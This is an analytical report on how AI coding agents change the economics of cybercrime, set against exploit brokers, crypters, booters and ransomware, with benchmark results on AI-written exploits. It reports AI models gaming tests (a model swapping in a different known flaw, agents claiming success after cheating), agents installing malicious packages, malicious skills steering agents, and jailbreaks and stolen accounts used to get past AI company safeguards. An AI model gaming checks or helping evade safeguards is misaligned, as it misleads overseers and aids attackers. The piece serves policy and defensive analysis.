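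A seller can still gain by selling more copies. Suppose each buyer needs only ten uses. A sole buyer will get about nine on average, because the exploit may stop working early. Ten buyers need 100 uses in total and will get about 43. If every use is worth the same, the ten together will pay nearly five times as much as the sole buyer, though each gets less than half as many uses. The seller therefore wants more buyers than the first buyer would like.

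Actual prices reflect this conflict. Toropov charged about three times as much for exclusive use as for shared use, so he earned more by sharing an exploit once he had four customers. Another broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, asked $105,000 for exclusive use of a Firefox exploit and $84,000 for shared use, so it would earn more from two shared sales than from one exclusive sale.

The actual risk that a single use will expose an exploit varies a great deal. An attacker who sends an exploit to a million people is much more likely to expose it than one who uses it on a single phone. Customers can also expose an exploit without using it. Hacking Team's leaked emails revealed two Flash exploits that it had bought from Toropov and that Adobe had not yet patched. If he had sold copies to other customers, they lost the secret too.

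With ordinary software, the same arithmetic helps the users. If each use of the date component has a 2% chance of revealing a particular fault, ten equally busy shops will find it ten times sooner than one. The maintainers can then fix it for all of them, and the shops can share the cost of upkeep. A zero-day exploit, by contrast, loses most of its value once it is discovered.

Exploit markets also differ from legitimate supply chains in the risks of sharing parts. At least two exploits in Netragard's catalogue escaped a sandbox (a barrier that isolates a program from the rest of the computer) using modified versions of the same technique, so one patch might have damaged both. Hacking Team also used a standard piece of code from another supplier, VUPEN. When the antivirus company Kaspersky traced that code, its report implicated several attackers at once.

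### Neglected components, helpful criminals and shared tools

Wide use improves legitimate software only if someone notices the flaws and users install the fixes. *CHASE* reports that one package on PyPI stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service from March 2021 until it was discovered in November 2024. By then it had been downloaded 37,100 times. If each download had carried a 2% chance of revealing the theft, the package would have been discovered after about 50 downloads on average.

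Many projects also keep using component versions with publicly known flaws. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) counted roughly 519,000 GitHub repositories whose files required such versions of 20 npm components, and roughly 155,000 for 20 Python components. These are rough estimates, and many of the repositories may be abandoned or experimental. Exploits for known flaws depend on this neglect, and exposure harms them less because the flaws are already public.

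Ransomware services offer customer portals and help with negotiations, which makes them look more like well-run software companies. Some crypter sellers also have order panels, support desks and lists of recent changes. One criminal service may also depend on another. Dolphin Loader, a service for delivering malware, is set up to send files through the cheap crypter EasyCrypt, much as the online shop depends on its date component.

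Maintenance and reuse therefore depend more on steady income than on whether a trade is legal. A seller who collects a monthly fee or a share of each ransom has a reason to keep customers happy. Sharing a tool among customers still makes it less effective, which is why crypters need frequent updates.

Security tools that both attackers and defenders use are harder to classify. Some crypter adverts on exploit.in mention red-team work, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. Legitimate customers can pay for such a tool's upkeep, and criminals then benefit from the improvements. Wide use also makes a tool easier to detect, because defenders learn to recognize it.

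Products with a legitimate purpose can also be malicious. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET found a toolset for AI agents that offered real red-team features but could also steal passwords and keep access to the user's computer.

### Criminals in the legitimate supply chain

Some criminals now put their products into the components that programmers download, instead of keeping them separate from legitimate software. Google tracks one financially motivated group as UNC6780. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that the group has compromised software on the registries PyPI, npm and Docker Hub. The group steals credentials that let it publish altered versions under trusted names, and it hides files in the folders that coding assistants use.

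UNC6780 then sells stolen logins for AI tools to other criminals. Attacks on the legitimate software supply chain can therefore feed the market for cheap AI access. The group's malware is now available as open source, and Google expects others to copy its methods.

Attackers also target add-ons for coding agents. On 29 October 2026, altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace of the coding tool Cursor. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, at most 5,000 users were affected. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the copies gathered information about the user's computer and tried to open a hidden connection.

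The altered copies were available for about eleven hours, according to the Japanese version of Cursor's notice, and a coding error apparently kept the backdoor from working on nearly all machines. A malicious component can spread as easily as ordinary software, but, like an exploit, it risks discovery with each new user.

ESET examined 900,000 skills for AI agents. The number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026, though part of the rise may come from better detection. The blocked skills are still only about 0.3% of the total, but a few malicious skills can reach many people. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied skills and added malicious code later. One family of these copies had 1.7 million downloads. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) demonstrated that a malicious skill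 can also steer an agent towards components that an attacker has chosen.

Agents add to the risk because they install components that no person may have checked. The security company Bloom found that agents install about 70 components a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on some programmers' machines (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). Bloom also reported a weakness in npm's publishing system that exposed more than 1,500 components, and GitHub took almost four months to fix it. Adebayo doesn't report that criminals used the weakness.

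Agents don't reliably catch malicious components. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* tested three models on projects that called for a component with hidden data-stealing code. Only Anthropic's Opus refused to install it, and only when it came from an outside address. Sonnet, another Anthropic model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 installed it without comment. These tests date from July 2026 at the latest, so newer models may do better.

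Ordinary criminals are not responsible for all of the surge in attacks on open-source software, which Amazon links to a North Korean group (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*). Criminals who use coding agents may also be among the victims, since they install the same components and skills as other programmers.

### Most of these obstacles don't apply to a coding agent

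A criminal who buys a coding agent from Anthropic or OpenAI uses the legitimate supply chain. He can try the agent cheaply, so he doesn't have to trust an advert or pay a guarantor. The seller has a reputation to protect and improves the product for all its customers. The agent also doesn't become less useful to him when other criminals subscribe. The two biggest limits on the trade in exploits are the lemons problem, where buyers can't easily judge quality before paying, and the fact that exploits lose value as they are used. Neither gives much reason to expect slow uptake of agents, so a forecast based on the small trade in exploits would underestimate the number of users.

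The need to hide one's identity could still slow criminals' uptake of coding agents, but it falls on the buyer rather than the seller. Exploit sellers hide who they are from customers and police, whereas Anthropic sells Claude openly. Anthropic may want to know who its customers are, and it can close their accounts. This affects only customers whose crimes the company notices, and some criminals avoid it by using stolen accounts.

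The lemons problem also arises when criminals buy from one another. Someone who pays a stranger for a stolen account or a packaged hacking agent can't easily tell whether it works or how long it will last. These products should therefore spread more slowly than the ordinary agents they are based on, unless they are discounted enough to offset the risk.

Coding agents also involve a loss of value through use, but this affects what people do with the agent more than the agent itself. The AI company has more chances to notice and block a jailbreak that thousands of people share. Exploits and disguised malware also become easier to detect as more people use them, whether a person or an agent wrote them. Coding agents can therefore spread widely among criminals while the most valuable things criminals make with them remain scarce or stop working quickly.

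## What changes when the tool can write exploits?

The evidence on cybercrime services comes from a time when few people could write an exploit, and everyone else had to buy one or do without. In 2026 tests, AI models turned known flaws into working exploits for a few thousand dollars or less. They also found and exploited flaws that nobody had reported. Most of these tests ran with guardrails off, and AI companies restrict access to some of the strongest models, so criminals may not be able to repeat the results.

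### Exploits for known flaws

To exploit a flaw, an attacker first has to trigger it, which often crashes the program. Security researchers call this a proof of concept. Turning the crash into control of the computer is usually much harder. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), agents worked from compiled programs without the source code. They triggered the right flaw in most tasks, but OpenAI's Codex exploited only 20% of them, Claude 6%, and the Chinese model Kimi none.

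A patch also helps attackers, because comparing the software before and after it shows roughly where the flaw was. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could use patches this way. They took 18 recent patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages, and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system.

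Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, wrote eight working exploits for Firefox and eight for Windows. It wrote the first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in computing, or about $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8, which the public can use, wrote two Firefox exploits and no complete Windows exploits, even with its safeguards turned off.

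Each set of exploits was only part of an attack. The researchers tested Firefox's engine on its own, so an attacker would still have to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits give full control to someone who can already run programs on the computer.

OpenAI's models have improved quickly too. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, arbitrary code execution, on 21 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on two, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

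That score probably overstates Astra's ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 39.0% on this test, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%.

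OpenAI has stopped using an older test, CVE-Bench, because its models had become too good at it. CVE-Bench covers flaws in web applications but not memory flaws in operating systems, as *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) points out. A near-perfect score on it therefore doesn't show that a model could take over Windows.

Models that anyone can download are weaker but cheap. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) ran several open-weight agents in parallel on ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws. This system exploited 157 flaws with the Chinese model GLM-5.3, compared with 129 for GPT-5.5. Counting failed attempts, each success cost about $116 with GLM-5.3 and $239 with GPT-5.5. The older GLM-5.2 exploited only 79 flaws but cost about $53 per success. These costs are low partly because ExploitGym starts the agent with a description and a proof of concept for each flaw.

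### Zero-days

In November OpenAI reported on a system of agents that searches the Linux kernel for flaws, exploits them and writes patches. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, one run dealt with 948 flaws that let a user with limited rights take over the computer, at a cost of $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 flaws with the same setup, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

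Not all 948 were zero-days. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of them, which still leaves more than 600.

OpenAI's security experts also told GPT-6 Astra to break into a well-protected browser and an operating system without hints. It had the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Breaking into the operating system took less than 12 hours.

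Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, had less dramatic results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results don't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's, because the targets differed and OpenAI's experts gave the model a great deal of time and help from other agents.

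Models seem to have improved more at writing exploits than at finding flaws, though the Linux results suggest that finding has improved too. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in June. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, it judged that the gain in exploit writing was large and real, but that the gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic's partners had found many more flaws, but they had also spent much more looking for them.

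### Which of these models can criminals use?

The most impressive results mostly come from models that criminals can't openly buy:

| Model | Who can use it | Result | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Vetted partners | 8 Windows exploits from 21 patches | Prepared test machine |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Approved defenders | 948 Linux flaws exploited | OpenAI's own system of agents |
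| GPT-6 Astra | The public, with limits on advanced security work | 39.0% on 20 recent V8 flaws | Settings for approved defenders |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public | 2 Firefox exploits from 18 patches | Safeguards off |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone who downloads it | 157 of 869 known flaws exploited | Proof of concept supplied |

Released models could write some exploits before Mythos. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits* describes a test by the security researcher Sean Heelan on a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. GPT-5.2 completed every task in the test, Claude Opus 4.5 completed all but two, and together they produced more than 40 exploits.

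GLM-5.3 may be the most important model in the table for forecasting crime because it is open-weight, so no company can cut off its users. It beat a model that was among the strongest for hacking in May, although *DoGNAVY-Exploit* tested it with the help of a specially built system. If open-weight models keep following the strongest models this closely, restricting access to a new model will delay criminals by months rather than years.

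### Making an exploit or buying one

Whether a criminal should make exploits with an agent depends on how often sellers cheat as well as on the price of computing. If an exploit for a known flaw costs $5,000 and one seller in five cheats, five purchases cost $25,000 and yield four working exploits on average, or $6,250 each.

Now suppose an agent succeeds once in ten tries, and each try costs $200 in computing and $300 for an expert to check the result. Ten tries cost $5,000, so making the exploit is cheaper than buying it. If checking costs $600 a try, ten tries cost $8,000 and buying is cheaper.

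In general, the agent is the cheaper choice when:

(*c* + *e*)/*q* < *P*/(1 − *f*)

*c* is the computing cost of an attempt, *e* is the cost of checking it, and *q* is the chance that it succeeds. *P* is the market price, and *f* is the share of sellers who cheat. With the numbers above, the two choices cost the same when checking costs $425 per attempt.

| Choice | Cost per working exploit |
|---|---|
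| Buy | $6,250 |
| Agent, $300 of checking | $5,000 |
| Agent, $600 of checking | $8,000 |
| Agent, $600 of checking, free computing | $6,000 |
| Agent, $600 of checking, one success in five | $4,000 |

If computing were free, the agent would only just be worthwhile for someone who pays $600 for checking. Doubling the success rate would help much more. Skill lowers the cost of checking, because a skilled user can recognize a hopeless attempt within minutes, and raises the success rate, because the user can steer the agent away from such attempts.

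Exploits are easier to check than most software, because an exploit either takes over a test machine or doesn't. Xiao and colleagues automated nearly all of this checking, but they first had to build the test machines and add a check for cheating. Their figure of $2,000 per Windows exploit covers only computing. A successful test also doesn't show whether an exploit will set off alarms on a victim's network.

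Setting all this up is a fixed cost, which favours sellers because they can spread it over many exploits. Suppose it takes $20,000 of work before the first try. At $5,000 per exploit, the criminal saves $1,250 each time compared with buying, so he needs 16 exploits to recover the $20,000. An agent therefore makes financial sense for someone who sells exploits for a living, but someone who wants only one would spend less by buying it.

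Sellers could then charge less than some people would spend making their own exploits. Suppose a skilled seller succeeds once in five tries and spends $300 on checking, so that each exploit costs him $2,500. If he charges $4,000, his customers pay an average of $5,000 per working copy after allowing for cheats. For an unskilled customer whose own attempts would cost $8,000 per success, buying is more attractive than it was before agents existed.

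Averages also leave out the risk of getting nothing. Ten tries, each with a 10% chance of success, carry a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of spending $5,000 without a success. The buyer has a 20% chance of losing $5,000 on one purchase.

Tries on the same flaw may not be independent. When Xiao and colleagues ran Mythos Preview 50 times on each of 18 Firefox flaws, it produced a proof of concept every time for seven of them. A success rate of one in ten could therefore mean a 10% chance on every flaw, or certain success on one flaw in ten and no chance on the rest. The difference hardly matters to a ransomware group that will attack anyone with an unpatched system, but it matters a lot to a spy who has to get into one particular organization.

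### Five assumptions behind the comparison with the exploit trade

A forecast based on the old exploit trade assumes that supply is scarce, that buyers have to take quality on trust, that they need sellers, that the skill is built into the product, and that the product changes little. Agents undermine these assumptions to different degrees.

The biggest change is that exploits are less scarce. The Russian-language market that Allodi studied offered 89 exploits in almost seven years, while OpenAI's agents produced more than ten times as many in one run. Exploits for fully hardened targets are still scarce, judging by Irregular's tests. Any particular exploit may also not work for long, because two people who use the same model on the same software will often find the same flaws, and one of them may report them.

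Criminals used to need a reliable seller, but trust matters less when they can test the exploit before using it. They now need a reliable test, because agents sometimes report success when they have cheated or misunderstood the task.

Some attempts that the benchmarks count as failures would be successes for a criminal, who can use any flaw that works. *ExploitGym* (2026) counts an exploit only if it runs code on the target, and OpenAI's version of the test also requires it to use the intended flaw. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* suggests that, in ordinary programs, aiming at the intended flaw is now the main difficulty. The benchmark's success rates may therefore understate what attackers could do, but they also overstate it in one way, because real attackers don't usually start with a proof of concept and a prepared description.

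Exploit sellers are less necessary, but they still have a role because a good setup has fixed costs. Criminals may also need them for access to a model. Sellers lose the customers who are skilled enough to use an agent and need exploits often, who were probably among their better customers.

The fourth assumption is about skill. The owner of an exploit kit put his skill into the product, and customers could attack only the flaws he had prepared for. An agent can work on a flaw for which nobody has packaged an exploit. According to Anthropic, engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a computer remotely and had a complete, working exploit by the next morning.

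This is good evidence that the user no longer needs to know how to write an exploit. But Anthropic's engineers were experienced with software, had a model criminals couldn't openly buy, and had colleagues who could judge the result. They also didn't have to pick a victim, stay hidden or make money. Agents did much of the technical work for the man in Addis Ababa, but he still seems to have had trouble making money.

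The product is changing. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had almost never written an exploit on its own. *Firefox 147*, a summary of Mythos Preview's system card, reports that in one test on a Firefox engine, Opus 4.6 gained full control in 0.8% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 72.4%. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that AI models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

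Early refusals are therefore a poor guide to how many people will eventually adopt agents. A forum member who gave up on an agent in early 2025 was rejecting a much weaker tool than the one he could use in late 2026, so a forecaster who assumes he will never adopt one will underestimate how many people eventually do.

### If exploit writing is a tenth of the work

A tool that can write exploits arguably doesn't change much, because an attacker also has to choose victims, get the exploit to them, move through their networks, avoid detection and collect money. If exploit writing is 10% of the work, making it instant speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1/0.9 = 1.11 (Amdahl's law).

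The 10% is an invented figure, and the actual share depends on the attack. It is close to zero for someone who logs in with a stolen password. In a laboratory test described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), exploitation was the hard part. An agent recognized 73.5% to 94.1% of the flaws, depending on the type, but only 44% of its attempts to exploit them succeeded.

The calculation also applies only to people who already carry out attacks. Someone who could never get an exploit may never have attempted an attack that needs one. Removing that obstacle lets them start, and the speed-up of 1.11 times doesn't include attacks by these new attackers.

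The more important objection is that agents may now do much of the other 90% as well. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts at a 32-step AISI test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts in May. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it also completed a second, previously unsolved simulation in three of ten attempts.

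AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the designers reviewed the network's security and did not deliberately plant a way in. They expected it to resist AI "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure fault stopped its last attempt, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

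These results suggest that agents can do more than write the exploit. However, AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. Of the technical tasks, agents may have improved least at avoiding detection. In Irregular's tests, average success on whole attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, but success at evasion rose only from 51% to 52%.

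None of these tests required the model to negotiate a ransom or launder money. Suppose exploit writing takes 10% of an attacker's time, other technical tasks take 50%, and dealing with victims and money takes 40%. If agents do all the technical work instantly, the attacker works 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. If they also halve the time spent on victims and money, he works five times as fast.

The bottleneck argument is therefore right about tools that only write exploits, but increasingly wrong about agents. It also suggests that criminals are likely to remain limited by the need to stay unnoticed and get paid. A criminal who can break into a network for $50 gains little from doing so for $5, because nearly all his costs by then come from those two tasks.

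### Exploiting flaws before people patch them

Most attacks use known flaws that companies haven't yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Attackers have to exploit these flaws before companies install the updates.

Attackers used to be fairly slow to exploit known flaws. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft published the patch, and attackers took at least a month to exploit 16 of the 25 known flaws that Mandiant examined in 2020. By contrast, Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in under an hour, and Mozilla's fixes had typically been public for 19 days before users could install them in a new release. Even a fairly fast company may need seven days to offer a Windows update to 90% of its computers, and it doesn't force them to restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview could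 have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those computers received the update.

Faster exploit writing has its largest effect on companies that patch reasonably quickly:

| Time to write the exploit | Days exposed if the company patches on day 11 | Days exposed if it patches on day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 | 60 |
| 1 day | 10 | 89 |
| 1 hour | About 11 | About 90 |

The slow company was already exposed to this exploit, but the faster one used to be safe and is now exposed for ten days. Cutting the time it takes to write an exploit from a day to an hour makes little further difference to either company. Once exploits take less than a day, the number of flaws attackers can exploit matters more than how fast they do it.

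Laboratory tests don't measure the time to a real attack, and the data on that are poor. Cogent Research analysed 69,159 flaws and concluded that attackers with AI had cut the time to develop an exploit from about 125 days to 12 hours, according to FeedBagel's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Achieves 72.4% Success Rate in Generating Browser Sandbox Exploits*. Even if the 12-hour figure is right, it covers only the development of an exploit, not its use against victims.

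Some of the change since 2017 would probably have happened without AI. In the market that Allodi studied, the typical delay before an exploit arrived was 75 days, and it was already shrinking by about 30% a year. Nine more years at that rate would have cut it to about three days by 2026, though an extrapolation that long is very rough.

Defenders have agents too, and OpenAI's system wrote a patch for each of the 948 Linux flaws. But it is much easier to write a patch that passes a simple check than one that fixes the flaw. *PatchBench* (2026) gave 11 agents 213 flaws to repair. It first checked whether the original proof of concept still worked, then tested each patch more thoroughly. One agent, based on GPT-5, passed the simple check 96.2% of the time but fixed only 42.3% of the flaws. Across all agents, the simple check overstated the success rate by a factor of 1.83. Spending more per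 task soon stopped helping.

*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) is a better test of repair because it covers the whole process. An agent has 90 minutes and $10 to find a flaw, trigger it and patch it. The patched program then has to pass its ordinary tests and resist a proof of concept that the agent has never seen.

Defenders have a harder time checking their work than attackers do. An attacker needs only one input that works and can see at once whether it does, while a defender has to make sure that no input works and that the patch doesn't break anything for legitimate users. If the patch is wrong, publishing it may show attackers where to look.

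Defenders have a large advantage because a correct patch protects everyone who installs it, while each attacker has to find victims who haven't. They can also search their own software first, with models that criminals can't yet use. But one search is not enough. A maintainer who used GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up Linux would have removed at most 166 of these flaws, leaving at least 782 for whoever got the next model first.

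## Do the measures that slowed crime services slow the use of coding agents?

Patching protects the targets of an attack. Police and AI companies can also try to keep the tools away from attackers. Police have tried this with booters often enough for researchers to measure the results, and closing booters usually reduced attacks for a few weeks. An AI company has much more control over its customers than police have over a booter's customers, but that control does less to stop criminals once they can download a model that is good enough for the job.

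### Closing booters reduced attacks for weeks

In December 2018 the FBI announced that it had seized 15 booter domain names and arrested three operators. This took seven working booters offline, including two of the three largest. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues counted attacks by recording booters' attempts to bounce traffic off decoy machines. Attacks fell by about 32% and stayed lower for ten weeks. The large booter that survived ended up with about 60% of the market.

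*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the same operation using five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary fall, and one booter soon returned at a new address.

Removing the place where booters advertised reduced attacks for slightly longer. HackForums closed its booter section in October 2016, after its owner spoke to an FBI agent, and attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks. Closing a single large booter, Webstresser, in April 2018 reduced attacks by 21% for three weeks. But attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

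Collier and colleagues made these estimates by looking for unusual drops in the attack counts and then matching them to events. They had about a dozen police actions and court cases to choose from, so a match could be a coincidence. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser takedown, for example, attacks fell significantly in the US and several European countries but not in Russia.

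In December 2022 police seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then working. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), some of whom had helped police monitor and rank the booters beforehand, tracked the effects in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Twenty-five of the booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized the domains of 11 booters, including nine they had also targeted in December. All 11 returned, typically within two days.

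Four separate sources recorded a fall in attacks after the December seizures:

| Source | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Fall | Fall after allowing for season and trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy machines run from Cambridge | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot, another set of decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Netscout, a security company (only the type of attack most associated with booters) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
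| The booters' own published counts | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

The last column converts the coefficients in the study's statistical model into percentages. For the Cambridge decoys, the coefficient is −0.4991, and e^−0.4991 is about 0.61, a fall of 39%. Even the adjusted figures may be too high, because attacks often drop around Christmas and the data include only one other Christmas for comparison. The effect lasted six weeks at most, and the May seizures had no clear effect.

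### Most of the activity moved

The history of crime services suggested that takedowns would move activity more than end it, and for booters this looks mostly right. The revived sites got only about 5,000 visits a day, compared with 20,000 to 25,000 for the old ones, yet attacks recovered. Customers presumably found new booters or other methods. A quarter of the internet addresses that tried to reach a seized site also tried at least one other, so many customers already knew of alternatives.

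However, 23 of the booters seized in December never returned, and two operators openly gave up and started selling their code or looking for freelance work.

Ransomware groups seem to stop more often. Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, in *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, examined 29 interventions, including arrests, sanctions and seizures of the sites where groups publish stolen data. At the time of the intervention, 17 groups had a working site. Seven of them stopped, two changed their names, and eight continued, typically with fewer victims. But the average ransomware strain lasted only 70 days in 2022, so some of the seven might have stopped soon anyway.

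The best-known case is LockBit, the leading ransomware group until British and US authorities disrupted it in February 2024. *Ransomware Extortion Falls 35% in 2024 Crackdowns and Resistance Rise* (Ilyas) cites figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis showing that ransom payments to LockBit fell by 79% that year, while payments to all groups fell by 35%, from $1.25 billion to $813 million. The takedown probably wasn't the only cause. The Record also points to the collapse of another group, AlphV, which cheated its own partners. Chainalysis told the outlet that payments were still ahead of the previous year's record around the middle of 2024, months after the LockBit operation.

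Ransomware payments fell another 8% in 2025, to $820 million, while the number of victims rose 50%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. That fall implies that Chainalysis had raised its 2024 total to about $890 million, so the 2024 fall was closer to 29% than 35%, unless the 2023 figure was also raised. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments, which would eliminate that year's fall.

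LockBit itself came back, listing 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, the fourth most of any group, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026). All groups together listed 2,122, more than twice as many as in the first quarter of 2024. The prediction was therefore right about ransomware attacks, which moved to other groups and then increased, but less accurate about income, which has not grown with the number of victims.

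### An AI company can watch and refuse its customers

Police can seize a booter's domain, but they usually can't see what its customers are doing or stop them from going elsewhere. The company behind a coding agent can see requests and block them one at a time:

| | Booter | Agent run by an AI company | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut off a user | The operator, or police who seize the site | The AI company | Nobody, if it runs on the user's own computer |
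| Who can see what the user does | Mainly the operator | The AI company | Nobody else, if it runs on the user's own computer |
| Lawful users who would lose from a shutdown | Very few | Most customers | Most users |

The last row shows why nobody can treat Anthropic or OpenAI like a booter. Closing Webstresser inconvenienced few innocent people, but closing Claude to stop criminals would take it away from millions of ordinary users, including the people who fix the flaws that criminals exploit. An AI company therefore has to decide which requests and customers to refuse, and will sometimes get this wrong.

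A company can also run its measures all the time, and a British campaign suggests that this can do more than a single large operation. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on Britain stopped growing during those months, while attacks on the US kept rising. Growth resumed in August. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, and they held attacks down for longer than the seizure of 48 booters did. However, this is only one campaign in one country.

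### Guardrails make large operations harder

Jailbreaks for mainstream models have been short-lived since late 2024, and by spring 2026 those forum members shared had become more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues argue that even guardrails people can get around add enough cost and trouble to keep criminals from building large operations on a model.

Guardrails can ruin a service that depends on jailbreaks but only inconvenience someone who works alone, because a jailbreak can be noticed sooner when many people use it. Suppose a jailbreak takes two days to find and works for five days if only one person uses it. That person has a working jailbreak for five days out of seven, or 71% of the time. If he sells it to 500 people and the AI company notices it after one day, it works for only one day out of three, or 33% of the time.

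Image generators provide some evidence that guardrails give people a reason to pay for a crime service. In 2023, when mainstream models made fake nude images of women hard to produce, one forum seller charged $1 a picture for them. In early 2026, Grok's image generator let users with no special skill make sexualized images of real people. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking prices over time to measure how well some guardrails work. Researchers could also track the price of jailbroken coding agents, although a falling price might reflect lower demand rather than weaker guardrails.

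The evidence from forum posts is weaker. Someone with a good jailbreak has a strong reason to keep it secret, since it will stop working sooner if they share it. So the posts may make jailbreaking look harder than it is. Criminals may also have other reasons for not building large operations on these models, such as a lack of skill or trouble cashing out.

Guardrails also do little about the most common criminal use of coding agents, which is writing ordinary websites and small scripts. Those requests contain nothing that would make a model refuse. Even in hacking, refusals can come late, as they did for the young man in Addis Ababa. Guardrails are therefore more likely to change what criminals do with coding agents than to stop criminals from adopting them.

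### A ban can cost less than a subscription

When an AI company closes a criminal's account, he can buy a stolen one. A stolen Google account sells for $80, while the official price is $250 a month, so he could replace his account every month and still pay less than an honest customer. He would still lose time and perhaps some unfinished work, so bans probably discourage beginners more than they discourage people who already know where to buy accounts.

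The records a company keeps after a ban may matter more than the ban itself. In the forum conversations Dupont and colleagues read, one member told others to treat every new chat as if they had been summoned to a police station. But the usual advice was to remove names and disguise requests. Fear of monitoring may make criminals more careful without making them stop, and careful criminals are harder for the company to spot.

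Identity checks could do more against resellers who open accounts in bulk to collect free trial credits. At discounts of 70% to 90%, a reseller earns $10 to $30 from a $100 credit. A check that added more than that to the cost of each fake account would make the business unprofitable. It would do much less against a thief who takes over an account whose owner has already passed the check. Forum members also trade ways to get past social media identity checks, so the cost of passing one could fall.

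Stolen API keys need a different remedy. If a key's owner limits spending to $100 a month, a thief can get at most $100 of use from it in that time. The architect who received a $25,000 bill would have lost far less with such a limit. Keys that expire quickly also help, because a reseller has to keep finding new ones. These measures can reduce the supply of cheap access without anyone having to identify the criminals.

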